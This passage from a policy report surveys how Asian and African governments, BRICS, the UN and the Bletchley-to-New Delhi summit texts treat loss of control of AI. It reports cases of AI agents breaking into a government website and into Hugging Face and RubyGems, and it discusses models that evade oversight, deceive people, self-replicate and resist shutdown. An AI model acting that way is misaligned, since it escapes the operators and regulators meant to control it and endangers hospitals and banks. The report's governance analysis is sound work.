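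Australia has already had a similar case. In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website, according to Kim's article on frontier regulation. The government considered the disclosure inadequate and in November announced plans for a law with compulsory incident reports, independent evaluations and a new regulator. South Korea has had a reporting duty for frontier models since January, but not independent evaluations or a new regulator. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 and now has a legal basis in the Act. The obvious next step would be to give the institute the right to test any model covered by Article 32 before the riskiest experiments begin.

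The Act does not apply to AI for defence and national security, for which the strategy council plans a separate law. The exemption matters because a model that escaped from a military laboratory would do at least as much damage to a hospital as one that escaped from a civilian laboratory.

### Japan: guidance without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law mainly promotes research, computing facilities and wider use of AI. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government measures, but face no fines if they don't. The law mentions crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as possible results of improper development or use, but does not mention loss of control.

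Japan's government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and advise the companies responsible. If a model escaped from a laboratory in Osaka, officials could find out what had gone wrong and recommend better isolation. This approach is more likely to work in Japan than in many countries, because large Japanese companies usually follow official guidance. It is much less likely to work with a foreign laboratory or a reckless start-up.

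Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), which the communications and economy ministries updated in March, come closer to addressing loss of control. They incorporate the guidance for advanced AI systems from the G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023. The process's voluntary code covers models that copy themselves.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, mainly writes guides and tools that help companies test their own systems. Its evaluation guide has ten headings:

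- toxic output
- false information and manipulation
- fairness
- high-risk and unintended uses
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- whether outsiders can verify the system

A company could work through the whole list without checking whether its model evades shutdown. The heading on unintended uses covers only what people do with a system. Japan's institute, like India's, has no authority to demand access to a model.

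It has done some work on agents with its partners abroad. In July 2025 the international network of safety institutes published a joint exercise that tested whether agents leaked sensitive data, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. Singapore, Japan and South Korea took part. An escaping model would use the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but none of the tests measured whether a model would try to escape.

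### Singapore: a research agenda and a manual for agents

Singapore has no general AI law, but its government has done more than most to get researchers working on loss of control. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading American and Chinese universities. The result, published in May, was the first Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. (The definition of loss of control quoted earlier comes from the 2026 edition.)

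The participants divided the research into assessing risks, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after deployment. They used "control" in the engineering sense of watching what a system does and correcting it when it departs from what its operators want. They called for work on monitoring, off switches, and methods that still function when a system tries to get round them. The document explicitly mentions loss of control, and it discusses only human control over AI systems, not sovereign control.

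The word "consensus" could mislead, because the document's supporters were researchers and no government signed it as a commitment. The document doesn't oblige anyone to do the research or act on the results. But the participants made a good argument for cooperation. Rival aircraft makers share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry, and AI developers could likewise share methods of control without giving away what makes their products better. American and Chinese researchers could both accept this argument, although their governments agreed on very little about AI that year.

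On 22 January 2026, the day the Korean Act took effect, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. The authority advises organisations that use agents to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make specific people accountable for it, and require human approval at important points, such as before payments or other actions that are hard to reverse. It also warns that people tend to approve too much once they trust a system.

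The framework lists errors, unauthorised actions, bias, data breaches and disruption of connected systems as the main risks, and has no separate entry for loss of control. But its technical advice includes running agents in closed environments with limited network access when they do risky work such as executing code, and being able to take them offline. A laboratory that had followed this advice in 2026, and checked that the connection was closed, would probably have contained its model. The authority could ask developers to follow the same advice in their tests, for example as a condition of public contracts.

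### Three neighbouring approaches

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Singapore belongs, published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and another on generative AI a year later. Both are voluntary and borrow a good deal from Singapore. The first bases the level of human involvement on how likely and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, an approach better suited to organisations that use AI than to those that develop it. The second covers false answers, deepfakes, leaks of confidential data and bias. Neither lists loss of control as a risk, though the second recommends investment in safety and alignment research. The emphasis on use makes sense for members that buy nearly all their AI from abroad, but it also means that the guides include little of Singapore's most advanced thinking on control.

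Vietnam chose binding rules in an AI law that the National Assembly passed in December 2025 and that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and one of its principles is that people must keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in all their decisions and behaviour. This is broader than the Brazilian bill's rule on supervision, which covers only high-risk systems, but the principle needs a specific duty to support it. The closest is the rule on serious incidents, which requires developers and suppliers to fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. The law doesn't explicitly mention loss of control, but these duties have no compute threshold, so they would still apply if a small model broke into a hospital's network. Vietnam would struggle to find enough specialists to judge whether a developer had really fixed the problem.

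In Kazakhstan, President Tokayev signed an AI law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Many of its prohibitions, including bans on manipulation and social scoring, resemble the European Union's. The law does not explicitly mention loss of control, but it classifies systems by their degree of autonomy as well as by risk. This is promising because an agent that acts on its own in a harmless field may deserve more attention than a simple program in a sensitive one. But autonomy here means how much a system decides without a person. A factory robot may need no approval for anything it does and still stop as soon as someone presses its stop button. Regulators would have to check separately whether the button works and whether the system could prevent someone from pressing it.

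## Development first: the African Union and the case for leaving the risk out

Vietnam's lawmakers made human control a principle of their AI law in 2025. Four years earlier, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's main human rights treaty, had gone further. Its Resolution 473 called on African states to keep AI under human control and to codify this requirement as a human rights principle. Such a principle would apply to models of any size, in any sector.

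The resolution gets one bullet point in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra that July. Human control is not among the strategy's eight guiding principles or its fifteen areas of action. Most of those concern helping Africans get and benefit from AI, through better data, skills, investment and computing power, and through its use in farming, health and education.

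### Ten headings and one mention

The African Union (AU) lists the main risks of AI under ten headings:

- the environment, including emissions, water use and electronic waste
- bias and discrimination
- privacy
- gender equality
- job losses
- unequal access to AI
- intellectual property
- social cohesion
- democracy and human rights
- indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage

The list does not include loss of control. In discussing democracy, the AU warns that technology developed outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, but that concern is about sovereign control.

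The AU's definition of AI barely allows for loss of control. It covers systems that operate autonomously, but only in pursuit of objectives "identified by humans". A misaligned system pursues an objective that no human identified, as the agent in the coin experiment did when it kept going to the coin's old position.

In a later passage on safety and security, the AU uses both words mainly to mean computer security, which involves keeping unauthorised people out, preventing data leaks, and finding and isolating breaches. It took its three kinds of threat (digital, political and physical) from an annex to a British government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. The main part of that paper has a section on loss of control, the risk the AU left out.

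The passage does include one danger that could arise without anyone intending it. A complex AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side strengthens its forces in response, and the other side does the same. Each move seems to confirm the prediction. This resembles passive loss of control, because leaders could overrule the forecast at any point but might not dare to.

The AU's strategy mentions catastrophic risk once, near the end, where it recommends that the AU Commission lead African participation in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks". The actions that follow include training diplomats, agreeing common positions before major events and bidding to host some of them. These would help African governments take part in the debate, but they don't make anyone responsible for studying the risk. Elsewhere the strategy calls for African-led research on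 the long-term risks of AI, which could include catastrophic risk.

Another AU proposal, an independent regional ethics board, would be more useful against loss of control, although it was not written for that purpose. The board would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. It would do this before development, the stage that Brazil's bill mostly exempts. But the AU did not explain how the board could compel anyone to apply, and a laboratory in California would have no reason to apply voluntarily.

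### The declaration signed in Kigali

In April 2025, Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa. President Paul Kagame told delegates that the continent must "not be just a market for AI but an active player", as Ochieng (2025) reports in *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*. Ministers and officials from 52 African states then signed a declaration, together with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital technology.

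AI Expo Africa's text of the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not mention loss of control, catastrophic risk or human oversight. The preamble does refer to the "foundational outcomes" of the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and the Bletchley declaration includes issues of control among the risks of frontier AI. Through that reference, 52 African governments have acknowledged a text that lists this risk, but the preamble does not oblige them to act on it.

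Their commitments are about building an industry. They promised more doctoral programmes, open datasets, shared computing centres and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and they announced a $60 billion fund. The governance commitments cover national policies, a platform for sharing knowledge, and rules for moving data across borders.

The signatories also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel to promote research on risks and opportunities. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had already nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, so the panel could draw on their experience if it took up loss of control. Its members could also study which African hospitals, banks and power companies an escaped model could damage most, which a global report can't cover in detail.

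### Kenya's eight concerns

Kenya published its national strategy in March 2025. CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts it as the sixteenth in Africa. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) sets out eight "key concerns" of citizens:

- jobs
- the digital divide
- control over personal data
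- ethics and public trust
- whether regulators are ready
- whether Kenyan companies can compete
- the quality of public services
- the environment

The concern about regulators comes closest to loss of control. The government fears that AI "might outpace the ability to govern it effectively", leading to misuse and harm. This differs from the risk of a system evading its operators, which could happen even if a government wrote excellent rules on time. A government with no rules would, however, have more trouble responding.

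In the introduction, the government gives automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance as examples of dangerous AI, and presents all three as misuse. It also defines AI, in the Kenyan context, as a tool "designed to assist and simplify human tasks". This definition fits most of the AI that Kenyans use today, such as bank fraud detection, but it will quickly become outdated as companies adopt agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves.

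The University of Cape Town's legal review, *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), argues that developers design agentic systems such as self-driving cars to reduce human involvement and oversight, which makes their risks hard to mitigate. If so, a rule that simply requires human oversight works against the product's purpose. A regulator would have to decide which decisions an agent must leave to a person, and accept that the agent will be less useful as a result. The review treats weak regulation mainly as an obstacle to adopting AI, but its argument about oversight is a good reason for an African government to address loss of control.

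### South Africa's withdrawn draft

The most relevant African text on powerful models is the short-lived *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies released for comment on 10 April, after Cabinet approval. The draft says that some "highly capable" foundation models present "unpredictable risks" and need their own regulatory thresholds, so that the same rules do not apply to every developer. It does not propose a figure for the thresholds or explain what the unpredictable risks are. The sentence appears, oddly, among measures to support research and start-ups.

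The department planned a National AI Safety Institute, which would work with similar bodies abroad and write guidelines and "playbooks" for AI safety. A separate regulator would audit systems and issue certificates. The government would regulate high-risk systems, such as those controlling water supplies, energy grids and emergency services, and set minimum competence standards for the people overseeing high-stakes AI. The Brazilian bill similarly requires supervisors to understand the systems they oversee.

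The department also proposed an insurance fund, modelled on South Africa's fund for road accident victims, to pay people harmed by AI when liability was hard to determine. If an escaped model damaged a hospital in Durban, the hospital might receive compensation without first proving who was at fault. The fund would not prevent another escape unless the government recovered the money from developers, and the largest developers are abroad.

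On 26 April, the government withdrew the draft, which Digital Policy Alert lists as revoked. At least 10% of the academic sources in its reference list did not exist, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). Chatbots are known to invent references, and if one was responsible here, this is a small example of passive loss of control. Officials could have checked every reference and rejected the false ones, but the text passed through a department and the Cabinet without anyone doing so.

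The proposal for separate thresholds for the most capable models does not depend on the missing sources, so the withdrawal does not discredit it. The Cabinet's approval suggests that ministers had no strong objection to the proposal, but it was one sentence in an 86-page document and they may not have noticed it.

### A common omission

Countries outside Africa also emphasise development in their AI strategies. The AU counted 67 countries that produced national strategies between 2017 and 2023, and found that they largely concentrated on business, competitiveness, research and skills. It also summarised the six stand-alone strategies that African countries had adopted by mid-2024 (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal). The summaries mention ethics, security, accountability and trust, but none mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. Each summary is only a paragraph long,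 so the omission is weak evidence about the full texts, but it does indicate what the AU thought worth including.

AI strategies leave the risk out partly because governments usually write them to attract investment and divide up the work of promoting an industry, and a minister launching one wants good news. At the launch in Nairobi, William Kabogo Gitau, the minister responsible, promised that Kenya would "not be a spectator", according to his ministry's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*. Leaving the risk out of a strategy is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than leaving it out of a safety law would be.

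The AU does not explain why loss of control is missing from its list. African governments could defend the omission with four arguments, built largely from material in the documents.

### No frontier laboratories

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but in 2023 it had only 1.8% of the world's 5,364 larger data centres, or about 97. The AU names the lack of computers powerful enough to train large models as one of the main barriers to African AI. On this view, a law on frontier models would apply to no one, and parliaments have more useful work to do. India's technology ministry reasoned similarly when it saw no need to pause its own research.

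The argument works for rules about training but not for rules about consequences, as the 2026 incidents showed. If a model escaped from a test in California and got into the computers of a hospital in Kisumu, in western Kenya, the hospital would need help whether or not Kenya had a frontier laboratory. The AU accepts the general point elsewhere in its strategy, where it gives the fact that countries share the risks of AI globally as a reason to cooperate.

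International law would not help the hospital much either. In its common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, the AU urges respect for state sovereignty. But if a private company's model broke in and no official had ordered it, Kenya would struggle to treat the intrusion as an act of the United States. Kenya would have to rely on its own criminal law and the company's willingness to cooperate.

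African countries may also be less able to withstand such an incident. The AU reports that power cuts are common in most of them and that national cyber defences need upgrading. A hospital with one technician will take longer to remove an intruder than one with a security team. But staff who are used to power cuts may cope better when the computers go down. The AU also suggests that Africa is less vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has digitised little of its heritage and culture so far. Paper medical records could make it less vulnerable too, because a model cannot hack them.

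But this protection shrinks as the strategy succeeds. The AU wants AI in clinics, schools, tax offices and flood-warning systems. Each new connection gives an escaped model another system to reach, so a government that puts development first has more reason to plan for loss of control as these systems spread.

### Few regulators

These governments acknowledge that they have limited capacity to regulate AI. Kenya calls its regulatory and legal frameworks inadequate for the challenges of AI. In South Africa, the department wrote that oversight institutions often struggle to keep up with the technology and that the country lacks the capacity to deal with risks such as algorithmic bias. The AU adds that its members differ widely in their skills, infrastructure and data laws. If a ministry has five people working on AI, time spent on models that evade shutdown leaves them less time to deal with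 a lending program that rejects women.

This is the most practical of the four arguments, and the South African draft supports it. A department that missed false references in its own document is not ready to assess whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities.

It justifies doing less, however, and choosing the cheapest useful measures. Many precautions against loss of control are ordinary computer security, which these governments want anyway. A clinic that can operate without its software, for example, can cope with either a faulty update or an escaped model. India's central bank told banks to assess their own defences against frontier AI, so it did not have to test any models itself.

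Governments can also share specialists. The AU proposes a centre of excellence on AI safety and security to study risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. One regional team could read foreign laboratories' test reports and warn 50 governments for far less than the cost of 50 national teams. If the money for the fund announced in Kigali materialises, 0.1% of it, or $60 million, would pay for such a team for years.

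### Harms that people already feel

In *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* (Gomera, 2025), Maxwell Gomera of the UN Development Programme wrote that the continent recognises AI's potential but struggles to gain its immediate benefits. The AU's figures support him. About 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023, and data centres met about a tenth of demand. Africans also already face bias, fraud and a lack of tools in their languages, while nobody has yet suffered loss of control in the strict sense.

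It is reasonable to rank harms that are certain first, especially for a government whose voters need clinics and jobs, but a strategy can also cover lower-ranked risks. The AU's strategy lists risks under ten headings, including intellectual property, and the review planned for 2027 could add loss of control as an eleventh without taking attention from the others. The argument from certainty also relies on evidence from before the 2026 incidents, which made the early stages of loss of control considerably less speculative than they were when the AU and Kenya wrote their strategies.

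The consultations behind these documents are a poor guide to what African publics think. For its strategy, the Kenyan government interviewed officials and development partners, and held focus groups with people from industry, universities and civil society. It also held town halls for technology communities at innovation hubs and ran an online survey. In March 2024, 40.8% of Kenyans used the internet, so a farmer without a connection had few ways to take part. The eight concerns are good evidence of what people who already deal with technology told the government, but they don't show whether Kenyans in general worry about losing control of AI.

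The South African department based its draft partly on 32 submissions about an earlier framework, far fewer than even the Indian committee received. With so few responses, the government can't claim that its citizens considered the risk and decided it was unimportant.

### Rules that could keep latecomers out

The last argument is political. Warnings about catastrophe can lead to licences, export controls and expensive tests that established companies can manage but newcomers can't. A $10 million safety assessment, for example, would hardly affect a large American laboratory but would force a start-up in Nairobi to close. On this view, African governments would be foolish to endorse warnings that others could use as a reason to exclude them.

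The AU complains that developed countries host most of the forums where governments discuss AI, that travel to them is expensive and that Africa has a limited presence there, but it does not accuse anyone of exaggerating the danger. Kenya reports widespread concern about "data colonialism", in which large technology companies extract data from Africans without a fair return. A government with these grievances has good reason to ask who gains from a new rule. It could also follow Mithun MK's advice to India and ask for wider access to AI in return for its support.

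Aiming the rules at the largest developers can solve much of the problem. South Korea's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is far more computation than any African company is likely to use to train a model on the computers now on the continent. The South African draft was moving towards the same solution, with separate thresholds for highly capable models. Staying silent would not stop other governments from writing rules, and would make those rules less likely to suit African developers.

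Thresholds do not solve the problem of open models. In Kigali, the signatories committed to a framework for open African AI models, and developers who can't afford to train a large model often start by downloading one for free. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a government worried about loss of control might want to stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. That would reduce the risk but hurt African developers more than American ones, who can pay for access or train their own. The AU's ethics board could ask for tests before release and argue that models that pass should stay open, but its members would first have to decide what the tests should look for.

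## What these states have signed together

In May 2024, ministers from India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to a statement about AI systems that deceive people, evade oversight and copy themselves without permission. The statement's wording was closer to the strict definition of loss of control than anything in their governments' own strategies and guidelines. The African Union left loss of control out of the strategy it adopted two months later.

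Joint declarations are easier to sign than national laws are to pass. A government can usually sign one without naming an official who must act on it, and it faces no penalty for ignoring it later. But diplomats argue over these declarations word by word, so the texts are good evidence of the language a state will accept. An international agreement on loss of control could reuse any wording its members have already signed.

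### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023) at Bletchley Park. They included Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye and the UAE. Russia and South Africa did not sign.

The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They said substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This last phrase concerns whether AI does what people want, so it refers to human control over AI systems, not sovereign control. The signatories did not describe what losing control would involve, so a government could have signed with only a minor failure in mind, such as a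 chatbot ignoring its instructions.

The signatories encouraged frontier developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control. They promised less themselves, resolving only to work together to identify and understand the risks and to act "as appropriate". They also accepted that each country might classify risks to suit its own circumstances, which is compatible with both India's six categories and Brazil's list of high-risk uses.

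The next summit, in May 2024, produced two government texts, in addition to the company promises that G42 and Naver joined. The leaders' declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) had 11 signatories, of which only Japan, South Korea and Singapore were non-Western. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to a longer statement. Most of the Bletchley signatories agreed to it, as did Mexico, but Brazil and China did not.

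In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might do this by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. Capability and propensity are two of the three factors in the International AI Safety Report. The ministers included the third, the deployment environment, among their criteria for assessing risk.

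This is probably the clearest description of active loss of control that India, the Gulf states or any African government has signed. It falls short of the strict definition because the ministers did not discuss whether people could regain control afterwards. They also wrote of "severe" risks, whereas the Bletchley signatories had warned of catastrophic harm. But they acknowledged the need to prevent misalignment as well as misuse, and asked for more evidence about highly capable agents, which the incidents of 2026 have since supplied.

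South Korea, which co-chaired the summit, later used nearly the same language in its August 2026 note on its ethics principles. Kenya published its strategy ten months after the summit and mentioned none of this. India's committee, which reported 18 months after the summit, did list loss of control as a risk.

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

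### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris contains no thresholds and does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or human oversight. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments from them. But in the paragraph on safety, the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation.

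Fifty-eight states signed, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Brazil and China returned as signatories, and South Africa and Kazakhstan signed a text from these summits for the first time. Saudi Arabia and Russia did not sign, and the United States and Britain declined to. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

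The annotated version of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the text to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The promises made in Paris, and apparently those made at Bletchley and Seoul, would therefore not cover a model that escaped from a military laboratory. Russia's ethics code and Brazil's bill also do not cover military AI.

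The most concrete result for developing countries was a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, whose founding members included Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The signatories also promoted open AI models, which the Bletchley and Seoul texts had not done, but they did not ask developers to test the most capable open models before release.

A year later, 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The United States and China both signed, and Russia endorsed a declaration from this series of summits for the first time. Other signatories included Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Oman, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. South Africa, Nigeria, Türkiye, Qatar and Vietnam are not on the list.

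The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety". Its section on secure and trusted AI covers security, industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation. The section's main product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A safety institute could add tests for shutdown evasion to the Commons, and a small country could then use them for free. The country would still need the developer's permission to test a closed model thoroughly.

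| Summit | States | Wording on the scale of harm | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 (29 since New Zealand joined in 2024) | "Serious, even catastrophic" | Unintended issues of control |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 | "Severe" | Systems that evade oversight, deceive people or replicate |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | None | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | None | None |

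The number of signatories more than tripled while the wording on control disappeared. The hosts' priorities may explain this as much as any limit on how many states would sign a text on loss of control. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France wanted to discuss public-interest AI and sustainability, and India concentrated on access and economic development. Of the 58 states that signed in Paris, 24 had already accepted wording on control at Bletchley or Seoul and had little reason to object to repeating it, although the other 34 might have objected. If the hosts' priorities mattered most, a future host could bring the subject back.

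A government does not withdraw an old promise by leaving it out of a new text, so the Bletchley signatories still have their names on the phrase about control. Bletchley is also the only one of the four texts that mentions control and that both the United States and China signed. The problem is the newcomers. Of the 90 states that signed in New Delhi, 62 had signed neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Seoul ministers' statement in their own names. (Some of them belong to the European Union, which signed both.)

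### BRICS and the question of restraint

Russia and South Africa have been more involved in AI declarations through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Its other members are Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran and the UAE. Saudi Arabia's status has been unclear since the group invited it to join in 2023, although Brazil's account of the 2025 summit counts 11 members, which would include it.

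At that summit, the leaders adopted BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025). They called AI a "milestone opportunity" for development and wrote that its global governance "should mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", according to TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). "Potential risks" could include loss of control, but could equally mean job losses or dependence on foreign suppliers.

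The leaders also issued a separate statement on AI governance. Cardoso (2025) reports in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* that it advocated open-source AI, worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge, and governance led by the United Nations. D'Auria's account for the Brazilian chair, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, describes guidelines for making access to AI fair and inclusive whatever a country's level of development. D'Auria notes elsewhere that Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, partners of the group rather than full members, also endorsed the statement.

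President Lula told the summit that AI must not become a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires. He had raised the same concern about ownership at the General Assembly in 2024. Open-source models would spread ownership, but nobody could withdraw a dangerous one after its release.

The BRICS leaders met again in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), they recognised that AI presents "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development. Mithun MK, who wanted India to negotiate a temporary slowdown, found commitments in the declaration on access, safety, security, international cooperation and digital skills. He accepted that the leaders had recognised the risks of AI, but complained that they treated safety as one desirable outcome among several and did nothing to restrain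 frontier development.

The leaders had limited time to respond to the calls for a slowdown. The heads of the American laboratories backed the idea that same month, and diplomats usually settle most of a summit declaration well in advance. The declaration refers to more than 400 preparatory meetings in 30 Indian cities (BRICS, 2026). But there were about two months to add a sentence on the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. On 11 September, the day before the leaders met, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

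The need for consensus was a larger obstacle. BRICS lists consensus among its basic principles, so any member can block a sentence it dislikes. In May the foreign ministers' meeting had produced BRICS's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* (2026), a form that hosts often use when ministers cannot agree on a joint text. China had little reason to accept a clause restraining frontier development, because the clause would have applied mainly to China, the member with the most advanced laboratories, and left its American competitors free. Mithun MK reports that President Xi Jinping proposed at the summit that the members cooperate on open-source AI and large language models.

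Mithun MK's description is therefore fair, but BRICS is not unusual. None of the four summit texts restrains frontier development either, including the two that both the United States and China signed. The BRICS leaders could have asked for something much less demanding than a pause, such as a promise by each member to warn the others when a model escapes from a laboratory on its territory. That would require little of China and would protect members with no laboratories of their own.

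Such a promise would also fit the group's main demand. In the New Delhi text, the leaders call for emerging and developing countries to have "greater and more meaningful participation" in global decision-making. A few companies decide how to test frontier models, and their decisions can affect hospitals and banks in all these countries. The group could reasonably ask for a say in those decisions without endorsing any prediction of catastrophe.

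### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had agreed to this in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, and the signatories in Paris had repeated the commitment. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue lets governments, companies and others discuss policy, but neither can order a company or a state to act.

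The Dialogue has an advantage over the summits because every member state can take part. Russia and South Africa, which missed Bletchley and Seoul, have the same right to speak in it as Japan. The panel's paper on the 2026 incidents dealt with loss of control more directly than any summit text since Seoul. If governments wanted a shared definition, they could use the panel's, although it is looser than the Safety Report's.

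The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. India sent Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports his speech, in which he said AI governance should rest on preserving human oversight, upholding human rights and preventing misuse. He said the AI Impact Summit had reflected these principles, but its declaration contains none of the three terms, so he was either referring to discussions there or overstating what his own government's event had achieved.

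Singh spent more of the speech on access. He argued that the Global South could not take a meaningful part in AI governance until it had closed "glaring capacity gaps", and that AI could help spread progress or multiply existing inequalities. But a government that cannot yet assess a frontier model can still have a view on whether a laboratory should warn the victims of an escape.

Singh called the Dialogue a "deciding forum" and urged governments to choose consensus over conflict before the choice was no longer theirs. In context, he was warning about divided governments, though a reader worried about runaway AI might take the last phrase as a warning about machines. He had just remarked that people quarrel over borders, ideology and pride, while machines do not, and he feared that technology would advance faster than diplomacy.

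In September the senior Indian minister Subrahmanyam Jaishankar chaired a meeting of countries from the Global South on the sidelines of the General Assembly in New York. According to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026), he told them that AI must not create new divides and called for closer cooperation among them as geopolitical tensions rose. India's diplomats at the United Nations still presented AI mainly as a question of who would benefit, although the summer's incidents were public by then and the technology ministry had listed loss of control as a risk.

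That emphasis is easy to defend, because most of India's partners want access and India gains influence by speaking for them. But if the largest developing country does not raise loss of control in New York or Geneva, smaller delegations may conclude that it is a concern for rich countries.

### Offers from Beijing and Washington

China and the United States have each proposed forms of cooperation. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with the Global South.

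Like the BRICS texts, the proposal appeals to governments because it promises technology and training to countries that have little of either. Joining such an organisation would not in itself reduce loss-of-control risk, and could increase it if the organisation mainly distributed very capable open models without testing them. But China's own standards committee has made preventing loss of control a principle. Members could ask Beijing to apply that principle to the models it shares, and Beijing would find it awkward to refuse.

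The American offer is about supplies. In November 2026, India joined nine other nations in an agreement covering critical minerals, chip design and energy networks, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The agreement aims to reduce reliance on a few concentrated markets, which in minerals largely means China. These friendly countries are pursuing sovereign control as a group, and the agreement may give India more reliable access to the hardware it needs.

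India signed on to both BRICS cooperation and an American-led supply pact within about two months, consistent with its long habit of working with rival powers at once. This could be useful, because few other governments could put the same proposal on loss of control to Washington and Beijing and expect both to listen.

### The signing record

The table shows which of the four summit texts each state signed individually and whether it belongs to BRICS. BRICS members adopted the 2025 and 2026 declarations as a group.

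| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul (ministers) 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | BRICS member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
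| Qatar | No | No | No | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
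| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Nine of these 18 states signed all four summit texts: India, the UAE, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, Chile, Kenya and Rwanda. India, the UAE and Indonesia also belong to BRICS, so they are well placed to introduce the Seoul wording there.

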